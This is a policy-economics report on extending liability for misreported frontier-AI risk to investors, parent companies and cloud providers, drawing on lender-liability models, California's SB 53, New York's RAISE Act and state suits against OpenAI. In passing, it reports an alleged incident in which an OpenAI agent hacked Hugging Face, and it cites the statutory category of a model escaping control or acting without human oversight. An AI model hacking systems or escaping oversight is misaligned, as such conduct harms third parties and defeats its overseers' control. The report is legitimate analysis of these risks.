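# Extending Liability for Misreported AI Risk to Investors, Parent Companies and Compute Providers

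## What would it mean to hold backers liable for misreported AI risk?

Extended liability is a legal rule that makes one party pay for another's wrong when the wrongdoer cannot. The best-known cases come from US environmental law. From the 1980s, courts held some parent companies and lenders of polluting firms liable for cleaning up land that the polluters could not afford to restore. The companies that build the most powerful AI models could likewise do more harm than they could pay for, and they are also the main source of information about how dangerous their models are. If such a company understates the danger, should the firms that own it, fund it or supply its computers be liable?

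A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and reports on their risks. Training takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and developers depend on others for both. Parent companies own developers, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Investors and lenders provide money in return for shares or interest. Compute providers sell the chips, or rent out the cloud data centres, that developers use to train and run their models. All of these are backers, and one firm can have more than one of these roles. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI and rented it computing power.

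Backers can lose a lot if a developer fails, but their losses are limited. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. A lender can lose its loan, and a compute provider can be left with unpaid bills. Ordinarily, none of them pays the people the developer has harmed.

### The judgment-proof problem

In the United States, someone injured by an AI system would normally sue under tort law, which lets victims of careless or dangerous conduct claim compensation. The prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful. However, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a court can extract no more than a developer has, so the threat of damages deters less once the possible harm exceeds the developer's resources. Such a company is judgment-proof. John Summers analysed these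 "disappearing defendants" in a 1983 article, and the standard treatment is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Because a judgment-proof firm treats its assets as the most it can lose, it takes too little care and takes on too many risky projects.

A made-up example shows both effects. A project will earn its developer $30bn if nothing goes wrong. There is a 2% chance of an accident, which would wipe out the $30bn and do $90bn of harm to other people. A safety measure costing $0.5bn would cut the chance to 1%. Since an accident would destroy $120bn in all, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $1.2bn to society, more than twice what the measure costs.

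Now suppose the developer finances the project itself and has no other assets a court could seize. After an accident, the court may order it to pay $90bn, but it would have nothing left to pay with. The measure therefore protects only the developer's own $30bn, and 1% of that is $0.3bn. Because the measure costs $0.5bn, the developer does not take it.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of project. If everyone's gains and losses are counted, this project stops being worthwhile once the chance of an accident passes 25%, the point at which the expected harm to others equals the developer's expected earnings. The developer would still go ahead at 50%, because it would have an even chance of earning $30bn and others would bear the harm.

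van der Merwe and colleagues put the limit rather starkly, writing that tort law cannot give a company the incentive to take proper care against harms larger than its capitalisation. In the example the effect is more gradual. If the safety measure cost $0.2bn, even the developer with no other assets would take it. And if the developer had $20bn of other assets, an accident would cost it $50bn, and the $0.5bn measure would just break even. It does not need to own the full $90bn before it starts to behave well. What matters is how much it can lose compared with the price of the particular precaution. For extended liability this is mildly encouraging, since a backer would not have to stand behind every dollar of harm for the incentive to change.

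Insurance is the obvious alternative, but it may not cover large enough losses. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, put the largest current liability policies at around $10bn. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about a thousand deaths at the roughly $10m per life that US regulators use. If the developer in the example bought such a policy, and the insurer could see whether the safety measure was in place and priced the cover accordingly, the measure would lower the premium by 1% of $10bn, or $0.1bn. With the $0.3bn that the developer saves on its own account, the total saving would be $0.4bn, still less than the measure costs. Weil regards the limit of insurability as an open question and used a far higher figure, $1 trillion, in the paper discussed in the interview.

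Weil's own remedy does not require holding backers liable. When an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. The developer would then face the penalty while it can still pay. However, this depends on smaller accidents happening before the large one, and Weil notes that current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

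The example also oversimplifies liability by assuming that the developer owes damages whenever an accident happens. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks US courts are unlikely to apply such a strict rule to AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, for instance in how the company tested or released the model. They would also have to work out whom to sue, since responsibility may be split among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised the model and the user. Bankruptcy can also cut claims short. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

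### The accident and the false statement

A backer might be held liable for an accident or for a misreport, which is a statement to a regulator, to investors or to the public that understates a model's risk or overstates its safeguards. These are separate wrongs, and punishing one won't necessarily prevent the other. As the example shows, a company that fears liability for accidents may still misreport the risk.

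The example also has a regulator, who lets the project run only if the chance of an accident is 1% or less and who has to rely on what the developer reports. A developer that takes the measure and tells the truth expects to earn 99% of $30bn minus the $0.5bn cost, or $29.2bn. A developer that skips the measure and falsely reports a 1% risk expects to earn 98% of $30bn, or $29.4bn, which is $0.2bn more.

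Damages for the accident do not reduce that gain. The developer loses everything in an accident whether it lied or not, and in the 98 cases out of 100 where no accident happens, there is no victim to sue. A court could double the award against developers that had lied, but this would not deter a developer that already cannot pay the original $90bn.

A penalty for false statements has the opposite gap, because it doesn't require the developer to reduce risk. If the regulator dropped its 1% limit and only required a published risk estimate, the developer could skip the safety measure and truthfully report a 2% risk without penalty. The public would be better informed, but the chance of an accident would be unchanged. Honest reports reduce risk only if someone acts on them, for example if a regulator withholds permission, a lender raises its rate or customers leave.

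Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a proven misreport might help victims win their case over the accident. That victory could be worth a great deal against a backer with money, though it is worth little against a judgment-proof developer. The two kinds of liability expose a backer to very different risks. A backer liable for the accident faces a 2% chance of a $90bn bill, or $1.8bn on average, however candid the developer has been. If it is liable for the misreport, it faces a claim whenever somebody can prove that the statement was false, even if the model never hurts anyone.

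### What counts as a misreport in current law

Congress is considering several frontier-AI bills but has passed none into law, and the clearest definitions of misreporting come from two states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act forbids any frontier developer from saying anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, defined as one that had more than $500m in combined revenue with its affiliates in the previous year, also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its frontier AI framework, the safety plan that the act requires it to publish.

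Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If the accident in the example were an unsupervised cyberattack by the model, reporting a 1% risk while knowing it to be 2% would very probably break the rule. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would not break it, however much harm resulted.

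The act excuses a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". On a plain reading, both conditions must be met, so a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but skipped the obvious tests could not rely on the exception.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ban and its good-faith exception almost word for word. The two laws differ mostly on deadlines, fines and ownership.

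| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one |
| Who pays it | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
| Who can sue for it | State attorney general | State attorney general |
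| Disclosure of owners | None | Yes, above a threshold |

Both states began with fines ten times as high. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10m to $1m and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's text as first signed allowed $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Neither act makes a backer pay anything. A parent company matters only to the revenue test, which includes the revenue of the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large group can therefore owe fines that it would not owe if it were independent, but its parent does not owe them. The developer most likely to be judgment-proof is an independent start-up with little revenue that trains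 a model above the acts' computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Both acts forbid such a start-up to lie about catastrophic risk, but neither sets a fine for it if it does.

New York requires large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held developer must list everyone who has a beneficial interest of 5% or more, or who held that much in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only holders of 50% or more of the developer, although federal securities law separately requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report themselves. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, risks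 a penalty of $1,000 a day.

This gives the state a partial list of a developer's backers. It leaves out lenders, compute providers that hold no shares, and any venture fund with only a 4% stake. Being on the list carries no liability. Another clause of the RAISE Act may matter more to backers because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or entity was responsible for a harm. A developer facing a claim after a disaster could use that argument against its own cloud supplier.

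### The suits against OpenAI

State consumer-protection laws reach further than either act, because they prohibit deceptive claims about a product whether or not the danger is catastrophic. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Their examples include an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

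Most of the harms alleged in the complaints are to individual users, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice. But the states also raise the kind of risk that SB 53 and RAISE address. They cite an incident, which came to light in July, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes the phrase "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" from Idaho's complaint, and reports the states' allegation that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the Hugging Face incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

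Arizona's complaint separates the two wrongs. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, lists its five counts. Three allege deception: that OpenAI made false statements about matters such as safety and human oversight, concealed design features that make users dependent, and failed to secure test environments, then hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. The other two allege unfairness, meaning that the product itself was dangerous or gave unlicensed professional advice, regardless of what OpenAI said about it. Across the eight suits, the states seek civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could stop the testing of advanced AI until OpenAI meets specified safeguards. On the same day, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

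Florida sued first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The complaint filed by the Florida Attorney General (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, but no outside investor or cloud supplier. One of the five entities is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of OpenAI's structure, so the state is suing a parent of a kind.

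### Fines that a developer can pay

The judgment-proof problem does not arise for the reporting fines, because any developer that California or New York can fine is able to pay. The smallest such developer has, with its affiliates, revenue of just over $500m a year, and a $1m fine is 0.2% of that. Limited liability restricts what victims could recover after a catastrophe, but it does not stop a state from collecting fines of this size.

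If these fines fail to deter, it is because they are small. In the example, the false report was worth $200m to the developer, so even if the state caught every lie, it would need a fine of about that much to cancel the gain. At California's rate, that means about two hundred separately proven violations. If the state caught one lie in ten, the fine would have to be about $2bn, which the developer could still pay in the 98 cases out of 100 in which its $30bn project succeeds. A legislature that wanted honest reports from this developer could raise the fine or improve the odds of detection, and would not need to hold its backers liable.

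Consumer-protection penalties fall somewhere in between. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted a million users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10bn. Settlements can reach that scale. Fortune notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18bn to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to young users of its platforms. A smaller developer might be unable to pay such a sum, in which case the judgment-proof problem would apply to statements as well as accidents.

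For most misreports, then, the developer's inability to pay is a weak reason to pursue its backers. A better reason would be that backers can find out things that regulators cannot. Lawyers and economists use "monitoring" to mean a backer's efforts to learn about and influence a developer's risk, through audits, board seats, contract terms or data on how the developer uses its chips. A backer liable for a false risk report would have reason to check the report before publication, but also reason to avoid learning anything that might later prove it knew the report was false.

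## Does making a backer pay for accidents make the developer more careful?

Making a backer pay for accidents does not always make the developer more careful. The backer will charge the developer for bearing that risk, which can leave the developer with less to lose in an accident. Whether the developer then takes more care depends mostly on whether the backer can check its precautions. Economists developed these results in the 1990s and 2000s with banks and polluting firms in mind, so the backer in most of their models is a lender.

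### How liability can reduce care

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) started the debate. In its model, the owner of a risky firm cannot pay for an accident and borrows from a lender in a competitive market, where lenders only break even on average. The law makes the lender pay victims an amount L after an accident. The firm then has nothing left to reimburse the lender, so the lender can recover the cost only by charging a higher repayment when there is no accident.

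Let K be the loan, p the chance of an accident and R the repayment if no accident happens. The lender receives R with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it receives nothing and pays L. It breaks even when (1 − p)R − pL = K, which gives:

R = (K + pL) / (1 − p)

The project from the previous section earns $30bn unless there is an accident, which has a 2% chance of happening and would wipe out the earnings and do $90bn of harm. Suppose the developer has no other assets and borrows the $10bn the project needs, so it must repay the loan out of the $30bn.

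| | Lender not liable (L = 0) | Lender fully liable (L = $90bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment at a 2% risk | $10.2bn | $12.0bn |
| What the developer keeps if there is no accident | $19.8bn | $18.0bn |
| What it gains by cutting the risk by one percentage point | $0.198bn | $0.180bn |

Now suppose that a safety measure costing the developer $0.195bn would cut the risk to 1%, and that the lender cannot tell whether the developer has taken it. The measure is perhaps for staff to look into odd behaviour more persistently before a release. Once the loan is signed, the repayment is fixed, so the developer compares the cost with 1% of what it would keep. If the lender is not liable, the measure is worth $0.198bn to the developer, so the developer takes it. If the lender is fully liable, the measure is worth only $0.180bn, so the developer skips it and the chance of an accident is twice as high.

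Without liability, the lender foresees that the developer will take the measure, so it asks for only $10.1bn. With full liability, a lender that priced the loan at a 1% risk would still need $11.0bn. The measure would then be worth $0.190bn to the developer, which is still too little for the developer to take it. The lender foresees this, so it charges $12.0bn.

With these numbers, the effect is small. Liability changes the developer's decision only if a hidden measure costs between $0.18bn and $0.2bn, which is why the example uses $0.195bn. But the effect grows with the risk. If the chance of an accident were 10%, full liability would raise the repayment from $11.1bn to $21.1bn, and the developer would keep less than half of what it would keep without liability.

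Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, give an example in which an accident is more likely. A taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a licence, which holds its value, and will earn another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and the owner can cut its chance from 20% to 10% through effort that costs $18. If the lender has first claim on the licence, it charges no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose, so the effort is worth $20 and the owner makes it. If the lender must instead pay any damages the owner cannot, it asks for a repayment of $389. The owner then has only $111 to lose, so the effort is worth about $11 and the owner doesn't make it. A milder rule, under which victims are paid before the lender, raises the repayment to $333, and the owner still doesn't make the effort.

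### When the lender can check

The result reverses if the lender can verify a precaution and write it into the loan contract. Take the measure from the previous section, which costs $0.5bn and also halves the risk. Without liability, it saves the developer and lender together only $0.3bn, less than it costs, so they have no reason to agree on it. With full liability, it saves them $1.2bn, its full value to society. The lender can ask for $11.0bn if the developer takes the measure and $12.0bn if it does not. The developer takes the cheaper loan and, after paying for the measure, is $0.7bn better off on average.

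That $0.7bn is also the most the two would pay for an audit that made such a contract possible. Without liability, they would pay nothing. The best economic argument for extended liability is that it gives backers a reason to spend money on monitoring.

*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994 working paper; revised version published 1997) finds that full liability for the bank leads to the right amount of care and lending when the bank sees both the firm's profits and its precautions. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, include the cost of monitoring in their model and find that lender liability still produces too little care. They prefer to require every firm to have cover for the harm it might do, from either an insurer or a lender's guarantee.

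A backer could probably confirm that an outside laboratory had tested a model before release, or that the developer had kept to an agreed limit on computing power. It would find it much harder to know whether engineers had taken a worrying result seriously. But when a parent company makes the safety decisions itself, liability gives it more to lose, and it can get the precautions it wants without a contract.

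### Why some liability may be better than full liability

In Pitchford's model, the most efficient rule makes the lender liable for part of the harm.

Making a lender liable can make a developer's owner more careful if the owner has wealth that it could keep from victims but could pledge to the lender. Suppose the owner has $20bn of such wealth. With no lender liability, the owner pledges $10bn to secure the loan and repays $10bn if all goes well. An accident would cost the owner $30bn, made up of $20bn in profit and the $10bn pledge. If the lender is liable for $10bn, it will insist on the whole $20bn as security. The repayment stays at $10bn, but an accident now costs the owner $40bn, so the owner takes more care.

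Beyond that point the owner has nothing left to pledge, so the lender can only charge for the extra risk. At $90bn of liability, the repayment rises to $11.6bn and the owner's loss from an accident falls back to $38.4bn. Care is therefore greatest when the lender's liability equals what the owner can cover after repaying the loan. In this variant, even full liability is better than none because it forces the owner to put private wealth at risk.

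Pitchford found that a minimum equity requirement, which makes owners put a minimum amount of their own money into the firm, could prevent accidents as well as lender liability. Lender liability can make the lender contribute more to victims. But in this example, the rule that minimises accidents would give victims only $10bn for $90bn of harm, and raising that payment would make an accident slightly more likely.

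Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If the law allowed only owners who could pay for an accident into the industry, the conflict between prevention and compensation would disappear. For harm of around $90bn, such a law would leave frontier AI to a handful of very large companies. Boyer and Laffont also point out that when the lender pays less, taxpayers may have to compensate victims, and raising $1 in tax costs the economy more than $1.

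Liable backers might demand that a developer hold more capital even if no rule requires it. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman in which a manufacturer's trading partners must pay any damages it cannot. When the partners are about equally rich, they insist that the manufacturer invest more, and its spending on safety rises with its capital. The results are less favourable when some partners are much richer than others. The reasoning could apply to a cloud company that would have to pay if its customer went bankrupt.

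If the developer has nothing to pledge, as in the original example, any liability on the lender weakens the developer's reason to take the hidden $0.195bn measure. But the lender will require the visible $0.5bn measure only if its liability exceeds $20bn. A liability of $30bn could lead to either measure. The visible measure would save the two parties $0.6bn. If the lender instead expected the developer to take the hidden measure, it would ask for $10.4bn, and the measure would then be worth $0.196bn to the developer, just above its cost.

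However, that outcome depends on the lender's expectations. If the lender expected no hidden measure, it would ask for $10.8bn, the measure would be worth only $0.192bn, and the developer would skip it, as the lender expected. *Lender Liability for Environmental Risk Revisited* (Ono and Maeda, 2003) shows that a competitive market can settle at either a low or a high chance of accidents for this reason. More liability raises the chance of an accident in the low-risk case and lowers it in the high-risk case. The second effect is not very reliable, because the high-risk case is unstable in their model: a slightly more trusting lender would charge less, the borrower would then take more care, and the lender would trust it more.

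### Bargaining power and the size of the damage

In 2001 the *American Economic Review* published two comments on Pitchford's article and a reply, all under its title, *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* In one comment, Balkenborg (2001) found that Pitchford's result holds when lenders compete, but that liability can increase care when the lender has most of the bargaining power.

To see why, suppose that the developer can borrow from only one lender, which can demand the entire $30bn. The developer would then keep nothing, so it would take no care. If the lender wants it to take a hidden measure costing $5m, it must leave the developer at least $0.5bn, because 1% of $0.5bn is $5m. Without liability, this isn't worthwhile, because the lender would give up about $0.5bn on average to save 1% of $30bn, or $0.3bn. With full liability, it would save $1.2bn. The lender can't pass its liability on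 to the developer, because it already takes everything, so it has to reduce the risk instead. It does this by cutting the repayment enough for the developer to take the measure.

With a single lender, liability makes the developer more careful, but from a very low starting point. Even when fully liable, that lender would pay for hidden measures only if they cost no more than about $12m. With competing lenders and no liability, the developer would take hidden measures costing almost $200m.

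Pitchford's model has only two outcomes, an accident or no accident. Lewis and Sappington (2001) let the damage vary in size and gave the lender more freedom in writing the contract. Che and Spier note that some of Pitchford's main results no longer hold under these changes.

Basing payments on finer outcomes helps because some outcomes are better evidence of care. Suppose a careful developer has a 50% chance of a year without even a minor incident, and a careless one has a 40% chance. A $2bn bonus for a clean year then costs the lender $1bn on average if the developer is careful, and makes care worth $200m to the developer. Suppose also that care makes a catastrophe only one percentage point less likely. If the lender spent the same $1bn on a bonus for any year without a catastrophe, care would be worth about $10m to the developer.

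In the reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's bargaining power and wealth weaken liability's perverse effect on care. But liability may still reduce care when a firm can act in several ways, and a firm that can secretly clean up damage can undermine rewards for avoiding accidents. Concealment would be a serious problem for AI, since a bonus for a year without incidents also rewards a developer for hiding them. Pitchford added that contracts may matter less than other responses, such as monitoring loan approvals and mergers.

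### Which projects get funded

Liability also affects whether a project goes ahead at all, and here it can do a lot of good even if the lender cannot see the developer's precautions. Suppose the $30bn project had a 50% chance of an accident. A lender with no liability would ask for $20bn, and the project would go ahead. A fully liable lender would need $110bn, more than the project could earn, so it would refuse. Lenders without liability would fund this project at any accident risk up to 67%, while fully liable ones would stop at about 17%. Counting the $10bn investment as a cost, 17% is also where the project stops being worthwhile for society. However, the lender has to know the risk to price it, and it may have to rely on what the developer reports.

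Making a backer fully liable can also stop projects that are worth doing. Boyer and Laffont study a firm with no money of its own that needs funding in each of two periods and can take precautions in the first against an accident in the second. If the bank cannot observe the precautions, making it fully liable stops too many projects, and the firm still takes too little care.

A smaller version of the AI project shows how both can happen. It earns $12bn instead of $30bn, and a hidden measure costing $20m cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. With the measure, the project is worth $0.96bn to society after subtracting the loan and the expected harm. But the developer will take the measure only if it keeps at least $2bn, which leaves at most $10bn for the lender. A fully liable lender needs $11.0bn even at a 1% risk. Without the measure, the lender needs just over $12.0bn, which is more than the project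 earns, so it refuses to lend on any terms.

Reducing the liability would get this project funded, but without the safety measure. For such cases, Boyer and Laffont suggest combining liability with a subsidy to the lender for financing the project. The subsidy here would have to be $1bn, and a legislature seems unlikely to pay banks that much to lend to AI companies.

Boyer and Laffont also consider a bank that can see the firm's precautions but not its profits, which managers can hide as perks or payments to related companies. The bank threatens not to renew the loan if the firm reports low profits, which gives the firm a reason to admit to high ones. A fully liable bank lends too little because it ignores the profit the firm keeps. Boyer and Laffont again recommend partial liability.

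After an accident, liability may increase funding rather than reduce it. *Environmental Risks: Should Banks Be Liable?*, a paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, finds that liable banks are more willing to refinance a firm that has had an accident. If the firm expects a rescue, it has less reason to prevent the accident. A developer whose investors would have to pay for its failure might also expect a rescue.

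### Who should receive the bill

According to the equivalence principle, if the developer and its backer can write any contract they like, it may not matter which of them the law holds liable. If a court fines the developer $5bn, the backer can supply the money and adjust the price of the deal to account for it, and the two can adjust the price in the same way if the court fines the backer instead. In *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, Hiriart and Martimort (2005, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2006) use this principle to ask when the backer's wealth helps prevent accidents.

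Their model has a principal, which could be a lender or a parent company, and an agent with no money that runs the risky activity. The agent chooses e, the probability that no accident happens, at a private cost ψ(e), and nobody else can observe the choice. If the agent receives an extra payment t when there is no accident, it increases its care until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, so t = ψ′(e). Nobody can make the agent pay after an accident, so all the incentive has to come from rewards. On average the agent receives eψ′(e), and its profit after the cost of care is:

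eψ′(e) − ψ(e)

Economists call this profit the agent's rent. In the example with a single lender, the developer received about $0.495bn on average for $5m worth of care, a rent of $0.49bn. Hiriart and Martimort assume that the regulator can reward as well as fine, and that rents are costly to society because taxes help pay for them. Even a regulator that controls everything except the agent's care therefore accepts somewhat less care than is ideal.

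Suppose first that the regulator can dictate the contract between principal and agent. The regulator makes the principal pay the agent a fixed sum whether or not there is an accident, and uses fines and rewards to give the agent an incentive to take care. The principal then has no influence on the agent's care, so being able to seize more of the principal's wealth achieves nothing.

If the regulator cannot control the contract between backer and developer, a powerful backer will try to limit the developer's rent, meaning its earnings above the minimum it would accept. The backer does this by paying the developer less after a good outcome than after an accident, which cancels part of the regulator's incentive. The regulator must then widen the gap between reward and fine, sometimes to more than the harm itself, and only the backer can pay a fine that large. The regulator can fully restore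 the earlier level of care if it can seize at least (1 − β)e²ψ″(e) from the backer. Here β is the developer's bargaining power relative to the backer's, e is the level of care, and ψ″(e) measures how quickly extra care becomes more expensive. If the regulator can seize less than this, care falls. When the developer has most of the bargaining power, the backer's wealth again makes no difference.

US environmental agencies are often not allowed to pay rewards. If the regulator can only impose fines, the disagreement between Pitchford and Balkenborg applies again. Fines larger than the agent's earnings from the deal can reduce care when the agent has the bargaining power, but if the principal has the bargaining power and little money, making more of its wealth available for fines increases care. Hiriart and Martimort conclude that the best targets for liability are financiers with a unique relationship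 to the firm. In AI, that would favour holding a parent company liable, or a cloud supplier that the developer could not easily replace, rather than one of many competing lenders.

A developer with several powerful backers is harder to regulate, because each backer tries to reduce the developer's rent and ignores the losses this causes the other backers. In the model, the total wealth that the regulator must be able to seize grows in proportion to the number of backers.

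All of this matters only if regulators cannot control the contracts between backers and developers, and for AI they mostly cannot see them. Even New York's ownership disclosures will not show the terms of loans or cloud deals.

The equivalence principle depends on the backer making sure that the developer can pay its fines. Pommey (2020), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, argues that a backer has no reason to do this if the regulator cannot see their contract. When the developer cannot pay, part of the fine goes uncollected, which leaves the two jointly better off. Charging the developer a larger share therefore has the same effect as reducing the total fine, so the law should charge the backer directly. This holds when the backer has most of the bargaining power. If the developer has most of it, charging the backer the full amount may lead to too much care,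 and the regulator should lower the expected fine.

### Requiring precautions directly

If a backer can verify a precaution, a regulator may be able to verify it too, and could require it directly. *Extended liability for environmental accidents* (Hutchinson and van 't Veld, 2005) compares such requirements with extended liability for a firm that can take both observable and hidden care. Under extended liability, the firm bears the full expected cost of its accidents but does not choose the best mix of precautions. More firms leave the industry than would be ideal, but the number leaving is the best achievable given how much care firms actually take.

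In their model, regulating observable care works better than extending liability, provided that the regulator uses it alone. Adding liability distorts the firm's choices further, possibly because it raises the developer's repayment. In the $30bn project, the repayment is $10.1bn if a regulator requires the visible $0.5bn measure and the lender is free of liability. Full liability would get the same measure into the contract but raise the repayment to $11.0bn, leaving the developer with less reason to take precautions that nobody sees.

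A regulator can demand an outside test as easily as an investor can. But it may know less than a compute provider about how a developer uses rented chips, or less than a board director about internal disputes over safety. The case for extended liability is strongest for precautions that only a backer can check.

### A laboratory test

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, tested the more basic question of whether people take more care when they must pay for the harm themselves. The 2013 working paper of the same title gives the full design. In each of six sessions in Jena, Germany, 32 students first added up two-digit numbers for five minutes. The best 30 earned money to use in the main experiment, so that they would regard it as their own.

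The experimenters then paired each potential injurer with a potential victim. Injurers had 40 units of experimental money, and victims had either 30 or 50. In each of five periods, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would take all the victim's money. The injurer could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%. Everyone made decisions as an injurer and learned their actual role only at the end. The experimenters then repeated the exercise once.

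There were three rules. With no liability, injurers never paid. Under strict liability, they paid for any accident, up to the amount of money they had. Under negligence, they paid only if they had not bought the precaution in the period of the accident. In theory, nobody would buy the precaution without liability, and everybody would buy it under the other two rules.

| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
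|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of decisions to take care | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Actual share, all sessions | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Injurer could cover the harm (victim had 30) | 47% | 68% | 69% |
| Injurer could not cover the harm (victim had 50) | 53% | 64% | 72% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the theory predicted. The difference between strict liability and negligence was not statistically significant. Many students protected strangers when they had nothing to gain, and liability seems to have increased care mainly among those who described themselves as selfish. It is unclear how much of this goodwill would carry over to a company under commercial pressure.

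Injurers who could not cover all of the harm took about as much care as those who could. But the experiment did not really test the judgment-proof problem, because the theory predicted that both groups would take care. Under strict liability, spending one unit to cut the risk by four percentage points pays off for anyone with at least 25 units to lose, and even the poorer injurers always had at least 35. The result is therefore little reason to think the problem is exaggerated for a developer that could pay only a small fraction of a $90bn harm.

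Another laboratory experiment, *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, did find that insolvency leads to too little investment in safety. It involved two firms that cause harm together, and the better rule for dividing liability between them depended on how solvent each firm was. Neither experiment included a backer that could raise its price or inspect the precautions. Angelova and colleagues suggested adapting their design to test extended liability.

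## Does it make the developer's risk reports more honest?

Extending liability to backers makes a developer's risk reports more honest only if the backers can find out the truth and gain by acting on it. Neither is certain, and some penalties give backers a reason to stay ignorant.

### The condition for honesty

A developer that cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from understating the risk

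Suppose a low risk figure lets a developer release a model a few months early, which is worth $1bn to it. If regulators catch one misreport in ten, the penalty must exceed $10bn to deter misreporting. A developer with only $5bn to lose will not be deterred, because it expects to pay at most 10% of $5bn, or $0.5bn. If a backer is liable for another $10bn, the two together expect to pay 10% of $15bn, or $1.5bn, which is more than the $1bn gained from misreporting.

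Better detection would do the same job. If regulators caught slightly more than one misreport in five, the developer's own $5bn would be enough.

However, the developer writes the report, and as with accidents, the backer may add its expected penalty to the price it charges. The developer pays that price whether it lies or not, so lying still leaves it $0.5bn better off. To change this, the backer could check the risk figures before it pays out the next part of a loan.

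### Backers that prefer the low figure

The backer may also profit from an early release. Suppose it is a cloud company that would earn an extra $0.6bn from hosting the model early. Its expected penalty is $1bn, so alone it would still prefer an honest report. But together the two companies would now gain $1.6bn from the misreport and expect to pay $1.5bn in penalties. The developer could give the cloud company $0.45bn of its $0.5bn advantage in return for keeping quiet, perhaps by signing a larger cloud contract, and both would profit.

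A parent that owns the whole developer receives the entire $1bn and could lose the entire $15bn. It prefers an honest report only if the chance of detection is above about 7%.

Competition can make the gain much larger than $1bn. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes frontier AI as an existential race for market share. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the point doesn't depend on insurance. If a few months' lead were worth $2bn, the penalty needed with a 10% chance of detection would double to $20bn.

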